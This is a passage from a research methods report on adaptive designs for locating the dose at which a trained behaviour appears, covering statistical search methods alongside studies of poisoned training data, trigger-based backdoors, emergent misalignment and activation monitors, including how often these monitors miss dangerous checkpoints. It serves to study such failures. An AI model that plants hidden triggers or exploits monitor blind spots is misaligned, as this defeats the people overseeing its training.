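is as large as possible. Moving the doses apart increases *c*, which helps to measure the slope, but it also reduces *p*(1 − *p*), because results near 0% or 100% reveal little. Setting the derivative to zero gives *c*(2*p* − 1) = 1, so *c* is 1.54 and *p* is 82%. The other dose is where 18% of runs are positive.

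If the researcher already knows the slope, how much a run reveals about the curve's position depends only on *p*(1 − *p*), so the best place for every run is the middle of the curve. A run at either shoulder provides only 58% as much information. Measuring the slope as well therefore gives up a fair amount of that information, and a researcher who wants only the tipping dose should stay closer to the middle.

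The best doses depend on the assumed shape of the dose-response curve. For a probit curve, they are the doses at which about 13% and 87% of runs are positive. Karvanen et al., in *Experimental Designs for Binary Data in Switching Measurements on Superconducting Josephson Junctions*, used a lopsided curve that rises slowly at first and levels off quickly. For that curve, the best doses are those at which about 23% and 93% of results are positive.

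In Lelle's sweep of poisoned examples, tipping doses differ between seeds by about 11%, including test noise. If those differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two best doses for yes-or-no results are about 16 and 20 examples (this calculation and the next are not Lelle's). The up-and-down search in the earlier replay alternated between those same two doses.

If each run gives a measured rate, and those rates vary equally from run to run at every dose, the best doses to test on a probit response curve are those where the average response is 24% and 76%. On the curve fitted to Lelle's data, these are about 15 and 21 examples. Rates from real runs vary less away from the tipping dose, so the best doses are probably somewhat further apart.

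In all these results, the best doses for measuring the curve depend on the curve itself, which the researcher does not yet know. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* notes the need for good initial estimates. With a poor guess, both doses could fall on the flat lower part of the curve. To reduce this risk, the researcher can spread the runs over more than two doses or update the guess after every run.

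### Neyer's test, QUEST and Psi

Barry Neyer's test for explosives takes the second approach. In *Comparison of the Neyer D-Optimal and 3pod Sensitivity Test Designs*, Neyer writes that the experimenter begins with a guessed range for the middle of the curve and a guess for its width.

1. The first test is in the middle of the guessed range. If the early results are all the same, the search moves outwards in growing steps until it has at least one positive and one negative result.
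2. A binary search narrows the gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive result until it is no wider than the guessed width.
3. The next tests use the D-optimal doses for the guessed width, until a positive result occurs at a lower dose than a negative one. If this overlap does not appear, the experimenter reduces the guessed width by a fifth and goes back to step 2.
4. From then on, the experimenter fits a curve after each result and tests wherever the next result would most increase the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which is the D-optimality criterion.

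Step 3 is necessary because yes-or-no results without an overlap are consistent with a sharp jump, so the width has no unique best estimate. A researcher who measures rates can skip it, since intermediate rates at two doses already show how steep the curve is.

Neyer, whose company sells software for the test, compared it with a newer design called 3pod in 4,000 simulated experiments for each setting. The two performed similarly in most settings, and 3pod was usually slightly better at producing an overlap. But Neyer's test did much better when the guessed range was far from the true value, because its steps grow as it moves outwards, while 3pod's stay the same size. This makes growing steps useful for a new behaviour, whose tipping dose could easily be ten times higher than expected.

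Psychophysics has two well-known Bayesian methods of this kind. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, assumes that the slope is known and places each trial at the most probable threshold. It resembles the continual reassessment method, except that here the middle of the curve is also the informative place to test. Kontsevich and Tyler's Psi method, from 1999, keeps a weight for every combination of threshold and slope. Before each trial, it calculates the expected entropy for every possible stimulus, as in the example above, and selects the stimulus with the lowest value.

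Psi would be easy to adapt for training runs. Each run would require updating a few thousand posterior weights, which takes a fraction of a second. However, Psi looks only one run ahead, and the quality of its choices depends on how well the assumed family of curves fits.

### Noisy binary search

Computer scientists have studied how many yes-or-no results a search needs if it assumes only that the curve never falls. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, model the problem as a row of *n* coins, ordered so that the chance of heads never decreases, and look for where this chance crosses a target *τ*, to within a tolerance *ε*. In our setting, each coin is a dose and each flip is a training run with a new seed.

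Their method starts with equal weight on every gap between neighbouring coins. With a 50% target, the most informative coin to flip is the one at the median of the weights. After heads, the method multiplies the weights below that coin by 1 + 2*ε* and those above it by 1 − 2*ε*, and after tails it does the reverse. Unlike plain binary search, this never rules out part of the range completely, so later runs can correct an unlucky result. A short second search then chooses among the places that the first search visited.

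The number of flips is approximately

2*τ*(1 − *τ*) × ln *n* / *ε*²

plus smaller terms. Gretta and Price also prove that no method can improve on this leading term in the worst case, where every coin is only *ε* away from the target.

Tightening the tolerance adds many more runs than widening the initial range of doses. With a 50% target and a tolerance of 0.2, a ladder of 32 doses needs about 43 runs and one of 1,024 doses needs about 87, so having 32 times as many doses only doubles the number of runs. Halving the tolerance to 0.1 quadruples it, from about 43 runs to 173 for the shorter ladder. If seeds have tipping doses that differ by 11%, a tolerance of 0.2 means finding the dose at which half of runs tip to within about 6%, and a tolerance of 0.1 means finding it to within about 3%.

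A real search should usually need fewer runs, because most doses on the ladder are far from the target and give the same result with nearly every seed. Gretta and Price's method may not save much on a short ladder. In their experiments with *ε* = 0.1 and at least 1,000 coins, it needed fewer flips than a binary search that repeats each test. With a billion coins, the binary search needed 2.3 times as many flips.

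### Level-set estimation

A researcher may want to know how the tipping dose changes with a second setting, such as the learning rate. Souly and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate raised the tipping dose considerably. Searching separately at each learning rate would make no use of the results from nearby rates.

Level-set estimation divides all the combinations of settings into those where the behaviour is above the target level and those where it is below. The boundary between them is the tipping dose if only one setting varies, and a curve if two do.

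The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar responses. After each run, it gives a predicted response *m*(*x*) and a standard deviation *s*(*x*) at every setting *x*, including untested ones. The standard deviation is small near completed runs and grows with distance from them. A common rule puts the next run where

1.96 *s*(*x*) − |*m*(*x*) − *L*|

is largest, where *L* is the target level. Suppose *L* is 50%. A setting with a predicted response of 50% ± 5 points scores 9.8, and one with 35% ± 20 points scores 24.2. The second is the better choice, because its response could easily be on either side of the target and the researcher knows much less about it. A setting with 5% ± 10 points scores −25.4, since it is almost certainly below the target.

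A Gaussian process does not have to assume that the response rises with dose, so it could represent the rise and fall that Clarke and colleagues found with their number lists, as long as the researcher lets predictions change over small differences in dose and includes some runs in the middle of the dose range.

Seno, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation*, applied the idea to cancer trials. Their design uses the interval design BOIN until two patients have had serious side effects or the trial reaches the highest dose. It then fits a Gaussian process and gives the next patients the dose whose classification is most uncertain. An optional weight favours lower doses for safety. They simulated 2,000 trials in each of 20 scenarios, with five doses and 36 patients.

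With the safety weight, the design found the right dose more often than the other designs in 16 of the 20 scenarios. Its average success rate over all 20 was 62%, compared with 57% for the continual reassessment method and 52% for BOIN (the averages are not in the paper). Without the safety weight, its average was 58%.

That last figure is the most relevant to training runs, which need no safety weight, and it is barely better than the continual reassessment method's. Oddly, the safety weight improves accuracy, possibly because the targets were 20% and 30%, and results at lower doses are less random, as in the example with 10 and 20 examples. The rule selects the dose that is hardest to classify without accounting for how noisy a result there would be, so favouring lower doses may partly make up for this.

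### A flexible curve for measured outcomes

*Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) uses the measured severity of side effects instead of reducing it to yes or no. The model sums 200 small decision trees, each of which divides the dose range into steps. One version fits the trees freely and then uses isotonic regression to remove any decreases in the fitted curve, and the other allows only trees that rise with dose. Lee compared both versions with three simpler formulas on seven curves, using 100 simulated trials of 45 patients for each curve and method.

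One of the tree models had the smallest average error on four of the seven curves. When the true curve was a straight line, the matching formula had an error of 1.2%, compared with 3.2% for the better tree model. When the line had a bend, the tree models' error was 3% and the formulas' was 10%. In these simulations, the tree models' flexibility added a fairly small error when the simple formula was right and prevented a larger one when it was wrong.

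Lee's numbers probably won't carry over to training. The trials could only raise the dose, in small steps, and the last dose given was the estimate. The highest dose a trial could reach was 55 and the correct dose was 50, so an error of 10% often means the trial went as high as it could. The design also chose doses for safety rather than information. The measurements had a standard deviation of only 0.1 around a toxicity limit of 3, far less noise than there is between training runs near a tipping dose. Lee's results are therefore better evidence for fitting a flexible rising curve than for any particular way of choosing doses.

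### Skipping runs whose results are already known

When results contain no noise, a search over several settings can skip a large share of the runs in a grid. In *Adaptive Grid Designs for Classifying Monotonic Binary Deterministic Computer Simulations*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to know when an underwater vehicle would break through ice. Even a simplified simulation took nearly ten hours on 120 processor cores. The same inputs always give the same result, and the ice is more likely to break when the vehicle is faster or the ice is thinner or more flexible. So if the ice holds at one speed, it will also hold at any lower speed or with thicker ice.

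One design starts with a coarse grid and refines it in stages. At each stage it drops every point whose result follows from earlier ones, then runs the point guaranteed to settle the most other points. In an example with two inputs, 16 runs gave the same information as a full grid of 81. For an ice simulation with three inputs, 29 runs replaced 125 and took about 12 days instead of nearly two months.

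With one input, the method is essentially binary search. With two, the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of grid points along one side, not the total number. A 17-by-17 grid of 289 points never needs more than 72 runs, according to Bai and colleagues' bound. The method's advantage over other adaptive designs shrinks as inputs are added, and Bai and colleagues recommend it for up to about four.

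In a grid of doses and learning rates, one unlucky seed near the boundary could give the wrong result for a whole block of points. A safer version would skip points based only on responses close to the floor or ceiling, and repeat any run with a response near the target level. The researcher also has to check that the response rises with both settings. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that a higher learning rate makes the behaviour easier to learn, but a rate that is too high can make training fail.

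### Sampling near the boundary of training failure

The closest machine-learning work to these designs appears to be a study of failed training runs. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained three kinds of small image classifier on two datasets, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) and whether the network used batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training). They counted a run as a failure if its final accuracy was below a preset level or its loss grew until the computation broke down.

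The runs were chosen in two phases. The first phase sampled broadly across all four settings. A logistic curve fitted to the results then predicted the chance of failure from the settings. About half of the runs in the second phase were chosen using this curve, favouring combinations of settings with a predicted chance of failure near 50%, and the other half were again spread broadly.

The result was 23,788 runs, about 4,000 for each combination of network and dataset. Of these, 63% succeeded, 29% finished with too low an accuracy and 8% broke down. The two kinds of failure together made up between 33% and 40% of the runs in each of the six combinations, so successes and failures were both well represented.

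These figures do not show how much compute boundary sampling saves. Naik and colleagues used it to create difficult test cases for predicting a run's outcome from its first few passes through the data. They don't say how many runs belonged to each phase, and they didn't compare the method with broad sampling alone. They also ran each combination of settings only once, so the data cannot separate the effect of the settings from that of the seed.

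An accidental overlap between two data files gives a hint about noise. The files shared 200 runs with the same identifiers, but the recorded measurements differed for 160 of them. Naik and colleagues attribute these discrepancies to small differences in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation. The discrepancies were concentrated near the boundary, so repeating a run exactly may give less consistent results there.

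After five of the 15 passes through the data, the model ranked a randomly chosen failing run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one at least 99% of the time. In the combination examined most closely, it still missed 19 of 289 failures. Most of these runs seemed to be training well at first, then levelled off just below the required accuracy or collapsed later. Stopping runs early based on such predictions would therefore be least reliable near the boundary, where most runs in a search for a tipping dose are placed.

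### When the extra machinery pays

For finding a single dose with few runs, these methods can improve only slightly on a well-chosen up-and-down search. Dividing the runs in Lelle's example equally between doses of 16 and 20 examples would be about 99% as efficient as the D-optimal design for yes-or-no results. Any further reduction in runs would have to come from reaching the right region sooner, and growing steps already achieve most of that reduction.

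The case for these designs is stronger when an experiment varies two or more settings. Up-and-down rules have no natural way to track how the dose at which behaviour changes varies with another setting, while a Gaussian process can use a run at one learning rate to improve its predictions at another. The number of runs also matters, because the most informative dose depends mainly on the researcher's initial guesses after five runs, but the data have more influence after thirty.

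A trusted formula for the curve also helps, because researchers can then use runs at one point on the curve to infer what happens at another. Li and colleagues' method for scaling laws benefits from having such a formula, but few behaviours have a response curve that researchers understand as well as a scaling law.

If the formula is wrong, experimenters who follow it closely when choosing runs may never find out. For example, if the formula assumes that the response only rises with dose, runs far above the tipping dose are expected to add almost no information, so the design avoids them. But those are the runs that would show the response falling again. Naik and colleagues guarded against this kind of error by spreading half of their second phase broadly. With a budget of 20 runs, a reasonable equivalent would be to place two or three at doses where the formula implies little would be learned.

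## Getting several doses from one training run

All the designs so far take one response from each run, because they come from fields where each patient or explosive charge gives only one result. A training run can give several, because the researcher can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through the run, and test each one. If the dose is the number of training steps, a single run may trace the whole response curve. If the dose is an amount of data, the researcher can raise it as the run goes on. Both methods save a lot of compute, but the curve they produce can differ from the one separate runs would give.

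### Training steps as the dose

Suppose a researcher wants to test ten equally spaced training lengths, the longest being *T* steps. Separate runs would take 5.5*T* steps in total, while one run with ten checkpoints takes *T*. In general, separate runs take (*K* + 1)/2 times as many steps as one run with *K* equally spaced checkpoints.

A checkpoint at step *t* matches the end of a separate *t*-step run only if nothing in the recipe depends on the planned length. The learning rate often does, because many recipes lower it gradually until the last step. If it falls in a straight line from *η* to zero over *T* steps, the learning rates of the first *t* steps add up to about *ηt*(1 − *t*/2*T*). In a separate run of *t* steps they add up to *ηt*/2. The ratio of the two is

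2 − *t*/*T*

so a checkpoint a tenth of the way through has had 1.9 times as much total learning rate as a finished run of the same length. The checkpoint curve would therefore probably cross the target level too early. A constant learning rate removes the problem.

In the workshop study *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested a model every two training steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in six runs, one for each combination of subject (medical or maths) and data version (correct, mildly wrong or strongly wrong). Each run had 210 to 281 checkpoints. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (made-up facts) and malice.

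With wrong medical data, hallucination jumped from step 2, and malice appeared at steps 14–16. By step 20, the malice score was 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. Park and colleagues report that hallucination led malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or about 40 steps. But the onsets they report are only six or seven checkpoints apart, so the larger figure must be based on a different definition of the lead. It also comes from just two runs. In the maths runs, hallucination rose above 60 while malice stayed near zero, so malice does not always follow a rise in hallucination.

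A single run also gives a separate curve for each behaviour the researcher tests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the Qwen3-235B run that became misaligned after step 12 showed no significant loss of truthfulness up to step 36. In a DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run, truthfulness had begun to fall by about step 3, but misalignment appeared only after step 36. As with other onsets, a longer test would probably have found these changes earlier.

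Saving hundreds of copies of a large model takes a lot of storage. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a method that avoids this. The first pass through a run records measurements every 100 steps but saves no models. A second pass repeats the run exactly from its seed and saves the model only at chosen steps, checking each one against a digital fingerprint from the first pass. After finding roughly where a transition is, a researcher could use this method to locate it more precisely. Repeating the whole run doubles the training compute, but saving a few checkpoints during the first pass would let the researcher repeat only the part around the transition.

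### Looking for the transition inside the model

Testing every checkpoint also takes compute, so an internal measurement that marks the step where behaviour changes would be useful. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a candidate when they produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, and found a sharp transition during training between aligned and misaligned regimes.

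Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. Following Turner and colleagues, they treated the adapter's weights as a vector *v* and measured how sharply its path turned at each step *t*. The measure is the cosine of the angle between

*v*(*t* − 5) − *v*(*t*) and *v*(*t* + 5) − *v*(*t*)

The measure is −1 when a vector moves in a straight line and +1 when it doubles back. Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200, but it did not match the rise in misaligned answers. The spike did not return when they then trained the same model on safe advice and again on risky advice. They found no reproducible internal transition that predicted when misalignment would begin.

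This is an imperfect test of the original claim. The spike came from a rank-1 adapter, but the misalignment scores that Rao and colleagues compare it with came from a larger, rank-32 adapter. They also tested behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, which could make a sharp change look gradual.

Even a real internal transition may not give the right dose. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, found that behaviour changed later than expected from the gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that they attributed only about 3% of the total change in behaviour to alignment, which degraded last, after style and persona. A spike in the gradients might therefore mostly reflect a change in how the model writes. For now, testing the behaviour is the only reliable way to find the step at which it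 crosses its target level.

### Raising the dose during a run

If the dose is an amount of data, the researcher can start with very little and add more as training continues. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, did this with models trained on DNA sequences instead of text. They planted sequences in which a short trigger comes just before a fixed, meaningless stretch of DNA. The response is the share of test prompts ending in the trigger that the model continues with an exact copy of that stretch.

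Checkpoints from one training run of a 100-million-parameter version of the model Evo 2 gave the response to one trigger at several doses. The response was 2% when planted sequences made up 0.35% of the training data so far. It was 14% at a dose of 0.42%, passed 80% at about 0.6% and reached 100% at 0.69%. A single run also showed that another trigger had no effect on a second, larger model at any dose up to 2%.

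The difficulty is that other things changed along with the dose. Let *f* be the fraction of training completed, *M* the total number of sequences in the run and *N* the number of planted ones. Koilakos and colleagues' schedule for Evo 2 makes the number planted so far equal to *Nf*². Since the model has seen *Mf* sequences by then, the cumulative share is

*Nf*² / (*Mf*) = (*N*/*M*) *f*

and is therefore exactly proportional to elapsed training. The checkpoint at 0.69% came twice as late in the run as the one at 0.35%, and its model had seen nearly four times as many planted sequences. The run alone cannot separate the effects of share, count and training time.

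The shape of the curve also depends on how the researcher defines the dose. In a rough probit fit (not in the paper), the tipping dose is a cumulative share of about 0.51% and the transition width is a factor of 1.2. If the dose is the count instead, the width is a factor of about 1.45, because the count grows with the square of the share. The model may also respond mainly to its current data, in which case the tipping dose would be about 1%, because the current share under this schedule is always twice the cumulative share.

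The learning rate also changed, falling over the run to a tenth of its peak, so a planted sequence near the end moved the weights less than one near the beginning. This would make late doses look weaker than they are. But most planted sequences come late, which would make the doses look stronger because the model has little clean training afterwards in which to lose the behaviour. Spreading the sequences evenly might therefore raise the thresholds, so Koilakos and colleagues describe theirs as lower bounds.

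In a fine-tuning experiment, Koilakos and colleagues trained a separate model at each dose. Every dataset had 50,000 sequences, and the response rose from 11.8% with 860 planted sequences to 76% with 1,720. The models all had the same amount of training and learning-rate schedule, so neither can explain the rise.

### Separating the dose from elapsed training

One control is a second run in which the dose rises at a different speed, with the same constant learning rate in both runs. The dose explains the change if the two response curves coincide when plotted against dose, and the amount of training explains it if they coincide when plotted against training steps.

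Souly and colleagues made this comparison in the resumed runs mentioned in the first section. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, for 300 more steps on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of marked examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, so one run could need 50 times as much data as another to reach the same number of marked examples. When that number was equal, the response was nearly the same across shares. For this behaviour, a researcher can therefore measure the effect of different numbers of marked examples using checkpoints from a single run.

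How the researcher distributes the examples across batches can still matter. When up to half of a batch consisted of marked examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates on marked examples, and putting more of them in each batch provides fewer updates for the same total. A schedule that raises the dose this way could therefore underestimate the effect of marked examples at high doses.

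Those runs all lasted only 300 steps, so they do not show whether the dose has the same effect early and late in pretraining. To test this, Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run and trained each on ten batches of marked examples at the same constant learning rate, with three seeds. All three checkpoints responded strongly after four batches, even though the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. With Pythia's original learning rates, the number of batches needed was about the same, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

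The timing did matter when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Twenty marked examples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, after the model had trained on harmless data. At the end, 100 or more marked examples worked very well if the learning rate was constant, but much less well if it had fallen steadily during the run. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference at 20 examples, but it means that a rising schedule could give the wrong tipping dose here even with a constant learning rate. The researcher would have to check the result with separate runs.

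### Branching from a saved checkpoint

The Pythia experiments use branching, in which several runs start from the same checkpoint with different doses. If the shared part takes *S* steps and each of *K* branches takes *b*, the total is *S* + *Kb* steps instead of *K*(*S* + *b*) for separate runs. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues combined three densities of marked examples with three frequencies of marked batches, and trained each combination for 100 steps from the checkpoint at step 71,000. Because Pythia's developers had already trained the shared part, the nine branches needed only 900 new steps, compared with about 640,000 for nine runs from scratch (this report's calculation).

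Branching avoids the main problem with a rising dose, because every branch has the same history before its dose begins and can be the same length. The branches can also use different seeds for their data order. To continue training as if it had never stopped, the researcher has to restore the optimiser's state as well as the weights. This state includes running averages of past gradients, which affect the size of each update.

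A branch shows the response right after the model has seen the marked examples, when it may be higher than at the end of a normal run. Souly and colleagues continued some of their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the models slowly switched to German less often. Models that had all reached a response rate of nearly 100% lost the behaviour at different speeds, depending on how the marked examples had been mixed in. In the Llama experiment, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the response close to zero. Two doses that look equally effective at the end of a branch may therefore have quite different effects on the finished model.

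Some behaviours fade much faster. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly quick recovery in their own model, but the recovery largely disappeared when they made the safe answers as short as the risky ones, so a change in format can evidently look like a change in behaviour.

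If the question is about the finished model, each branch should continue with as much clean training as the real recipe would include after the marked data. The extra training reduces the compute saved by branching, but a branch from late in pretraining is still far shorter than a full run.

### Internal signals as a cheaper test

An internal measurement can also help on the flat floor of a response curve. For example, the feature that Wang and colleagues tracked rose at a lower dose than misaligned behaviour did. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on their misalignment test. Wang and colleagues compared separately trained models, though, so their results do not show that the feature would rise early within a single run.

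In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested an internal signal at successive checkpoints. For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found seven directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint, the model reads 115 neutral prompts, and the monitor measures how far its average activity has moved along each direction since training began. A statistical model then converts the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The method needs little compute because the fine-tuned model doesn't have to write answers and no other model has to grade them.

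Nghiem and colleagues counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On three datasets that they had not used to build the monitor, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms among 251 safe ones. But it gave advance warning in only four of the 24 runs that became dangerous. In 16 it raised the alarm at the checkpoint where misaligned answers first exceeded 6%, and in the other four it did so later. The monitor is therefore more useful for choosing which checkpoints to test fully than for predicting when a run will become dangerous.

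Internal activity also changes when the training data is harmless. In a control experiment, Nghiem and colleagues paired each piece of dangerous advice about extreme sports with safe advice on the same question. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the safe advice moved its internal activity 72% as far as training on the dangerous advice did, but almost none of its answers after the safe training were misaligned. The pattern of movement across all seven directions distinguished safe from dangerous training much better than the total distance did.

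Building the monitor took 12 training runs for each model, all with behavioural tests at their checkpoints. A search for one tipping dose might use that many runs, so the method saves runs only if the researcher plans many searches on the same model. The calibration also has to match the training recipe. When Nghiem and colleagues switched from adapters to training all the weights, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all of them at first and 16% after they refitted it with data from that model.

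A researcher could use such a signal to choose the next dose, for example by taking smaller steps once the signal starts to rise, but should still estimate the tipping dose from the behaviour itself.

### Why many checkpoints still count as one run

A curve with 281 points looks precise, but all the points share one seed. Like extra test outputs, extra checkpoints cannot make up for having too few seeds. Suppose that seeds' tipping doses have a standard deviation of *τ* on a logarithmic scale, and that a single checkpoint would locate its own run's tipping dose with a standard error of *s*. With *R* runs and *K* useful checkpoints in each, the variance of the average is roughly

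*τ*²/*R* + *s*²/(*RK*)

If *τ* is 10% and *s* is 20%, one run with 25 checkpoints has a standard error of about 11%, and adding more checkpoints cannot bring it below 10%. Four runs with five checkpoints each have a standard error of about 7%. The formula understates the standard error because it assumes that errors at neighbouring checkpoints are independent.

Nghiem and colleagues handled this correctly by resampling whole runs, not single checkpoints, to calculate confidence intervals. One of their simpler comparison monitors raised false alarms at 25.5% of the 251 safe checkpoints, with a 95% interval of 11.8% to 42%. Treating the checkpoints as independent would have given an interval of about 20% to 31% (this calculation is not in the paper). About 32 independent checkpoints would give the wider interval, and that number is close to the 36 runs in the experiment.

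Some studies have only one run to resample. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a paper on robot control, compares 181 checkpoints from a single run and states that its intervals do not account for differences between seeds. The intervals also do not correct for picking particular checkpoints after seeing the results.

That second problem affects anyone who reports the first checkpoint above the target level. Suppose the true response has levelled off at 40%, the target is 50%, and each test has a standard error of 5 points. A single checkpoint then has about a 2% chance of scoring above 50%, but the chance that at least one of 30 checkpoints does so is about 50%. Real scores can vary even more. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) tested checkpoints from two reinforcement-learning runs on 19 tasks and found that scores ranged from 14 to 19 and differed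 even between nearby checkpoints.

It is safer to fit a curve to all the checkpoints of a run and take the tipping dose from the curve. With several runs, the researcher should fit each one separately and calculate the uncertainty from the spread between their tipping doses. If the budget allows only one run with checkpoints, that run is best used to find a rough bracket for the tipping dose. Separate runs, each with a new seed and the full training recipe, can then test doses inside the bracket.

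## Running in parallel and counting the compute saved

An adaptive search needs fewer training runs than a grid sweep, but the researcher must wait for results before choosing the next doses. If each run takes two days, 20 sequential runs take 40 days, while a cluster that can train 96 models at once finishes a 96-run grid in two days.

### Rounds against runs

Suppose that results contain no noise and that the researcher has already tested both ends of the range. Between them are 31 intervals, as on a ladder from 10 to 10,000 examples with a ratio of 1.25. A round of *b* runs at evenly spaced doses cuts the range into *b* + 1 parts, and the results show which part contains the tipping dose. The number of rounds is therefore

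ln 31 / ln(*b* + 1)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Runs per round | Rounds | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 |

The first row is the halving search described earlier. Snir (1985) proved in *On Parallel Searching* that no other placement of the same number of runs per round can guarantee fewer rounds. Adding parallel runs reduces the number of rounds only slowly. Halving the number takes three runs per round instead of one, and cutting it to a third takes seven.

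A search can use fewer runs if its rounds differ in size. A round of three followed by two rounds of two divides the range into 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 parts, so seven runs are enough for a three-round search. The smallest possible totals for one, two, three, four and five rounds are 30, 10, 7, 6 and 5 runs. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, showed that with *k* rounds and *n* possible positions, the total grows in proportion to *k* × *n*^(1/*k*). A one-round search needs so many runs because they must cover every possible answer. Adding a second round saves 20 runs, and the next three rounds together save only five more.

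Waiting for each result before choosing the next dose saves more compute when the results are noisy. Gretta and Price's method needs about 43 runs for 32 doses and a tolerance of 0.2, and because it chooses a new dose after every run, these would take 43 rounds. Plain binary search with repeated tests takes five rounds, because all the repeats at one dose can run together. In the worst case for that tolerance, each run points the wrong way 30% of the time. A majority vote of 23 runs is then wrong about 2% of the time, and five such rounds use 115 runs (this calculation is not in the paper). Binary search would therefore take about a ninth of the time that Gretta and Price's method takes, but use nearly three times the compute.

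Drug trials have a similar trade-off. Wheeler and colleagues write that treating one patient at a time is more accurate than treating several at the same dose, though the trial takes longer. Grouping training runs loses less accuracy, because each run in a round can have a different dose.

Published savings may not account for time spent waiting for runs to finish. Li and colleagues' method for scaling laws selects one run at a time, and they leave batches to future work. Their figure of about 10% of the budget therefore refers to training compute and does not measure how long the experiment takes.

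### Results that arrive at different times

Runs that start together may finish at different times, so machines can stand idle if each round must wait for its slowest run. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes this problem in successive halving, a method for tuning training settings that trains many settings briefly and continues only the best. The asynchronous version in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) removes the wait. It continues a setting as soon as the finished results justify doing so, and when no setting qualifies, it starts a new one on the free machine.

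Cancer trials can wait much longer, because some side effects of radiotherapy appear months after treatment. Van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in Running Early-Phase Trials*, explain a time-to-event version of the continual reassessment method, which gives unfinished patients partial weight. Suppose the follow-up lasts *T* weeks and a patient has had no serious side effect after *t* weeks. If the predicted risk at that patient's dose is *F*, the probability that enters the calculation is

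1 − (*t*/*T*) *F*

If the risk of a serious side effect is 40%, a patient who has had none halfway through the observation period counts as an outcome with probability 0.8, compared with 0.6 at the end. A serious side effect counts in full as soon as it happens.

This can make a trial much shorter. In *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024) reconstructed a pancreatic cancer trial that took 75.4 weeks with this design. They estimate that waiting for complete follow-up would have taken 162 weeks with the same number of patients.

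Partial weights are harder to justify for training. The simple formula assumes that side effects are about equally likely at any time during follow-up, but a model may acquire a behaviour only near the end of its run. A half-finished run that hasn't shown the behaviour should then count for much less than half a result. The researcher could estimate better weights from the checkpoints of finished runs, though this is hardly worth the effort in a search of 20 runs.

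Van Werkhoven and colleagues also describe a simpler check that works just as well for training. The researcher first assumes that every unfinished patient will have a serious side effect, then that none will. If the next dose is the same in both cases, there is no reason to wait for their results.

For example, suppose runs at 10, 32 and 100 examples start together, and those at 10 and 32 finish first, with responses of 2% and 98%. The response crosses 50% somewhere between 10 and 32 whatever the result at 100, so the next round can start there. If the run at 32 finishes last instead, the researcher needs its result to know which side of 32 to search. They can wait for it, or use free machines to test one dose on each side. Another good use for an idle machine is a control run at zero dose, which the experiment needs anyway.

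When higher doses take longer to train, the first results come from low doses. Curve fitting can handle this because it takes each result's dose into account. An up-and-down rule that reacts to the latest result may choose different doses depending on which machine finished first, so the researcher should give it the results in the order the runs started.

### Where the saving comes from

Lelle's fine sweep is detailed enough to estimate how many runs an adaptive search would save. The estimates, which are not Lelle's, assume that every run takes the same compute, seeds are independent, and the response rises only once, with a transition width of about a factor of 1.27.

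A straight line fitted to the 30 runs between 15 and 24 poisoned examples rises by 7.6 percentage points per example and crosses 50% at 18.1 examples. Individual runs vary around the line with a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the estimated tipping dose has a standard error of about 0.37 examples, or 2%. If Lelle had known the slope and trained every model at the tipping dose, 24 runs would have given the same precision.

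Perfect placement inside the transition would therefore have saved only six runs out of 30. A real search would save less, because nobody knows the tipping dose at the start. The calculation also assumes equal scatter at every dose, but Lelle's runs scattered most near the middle.

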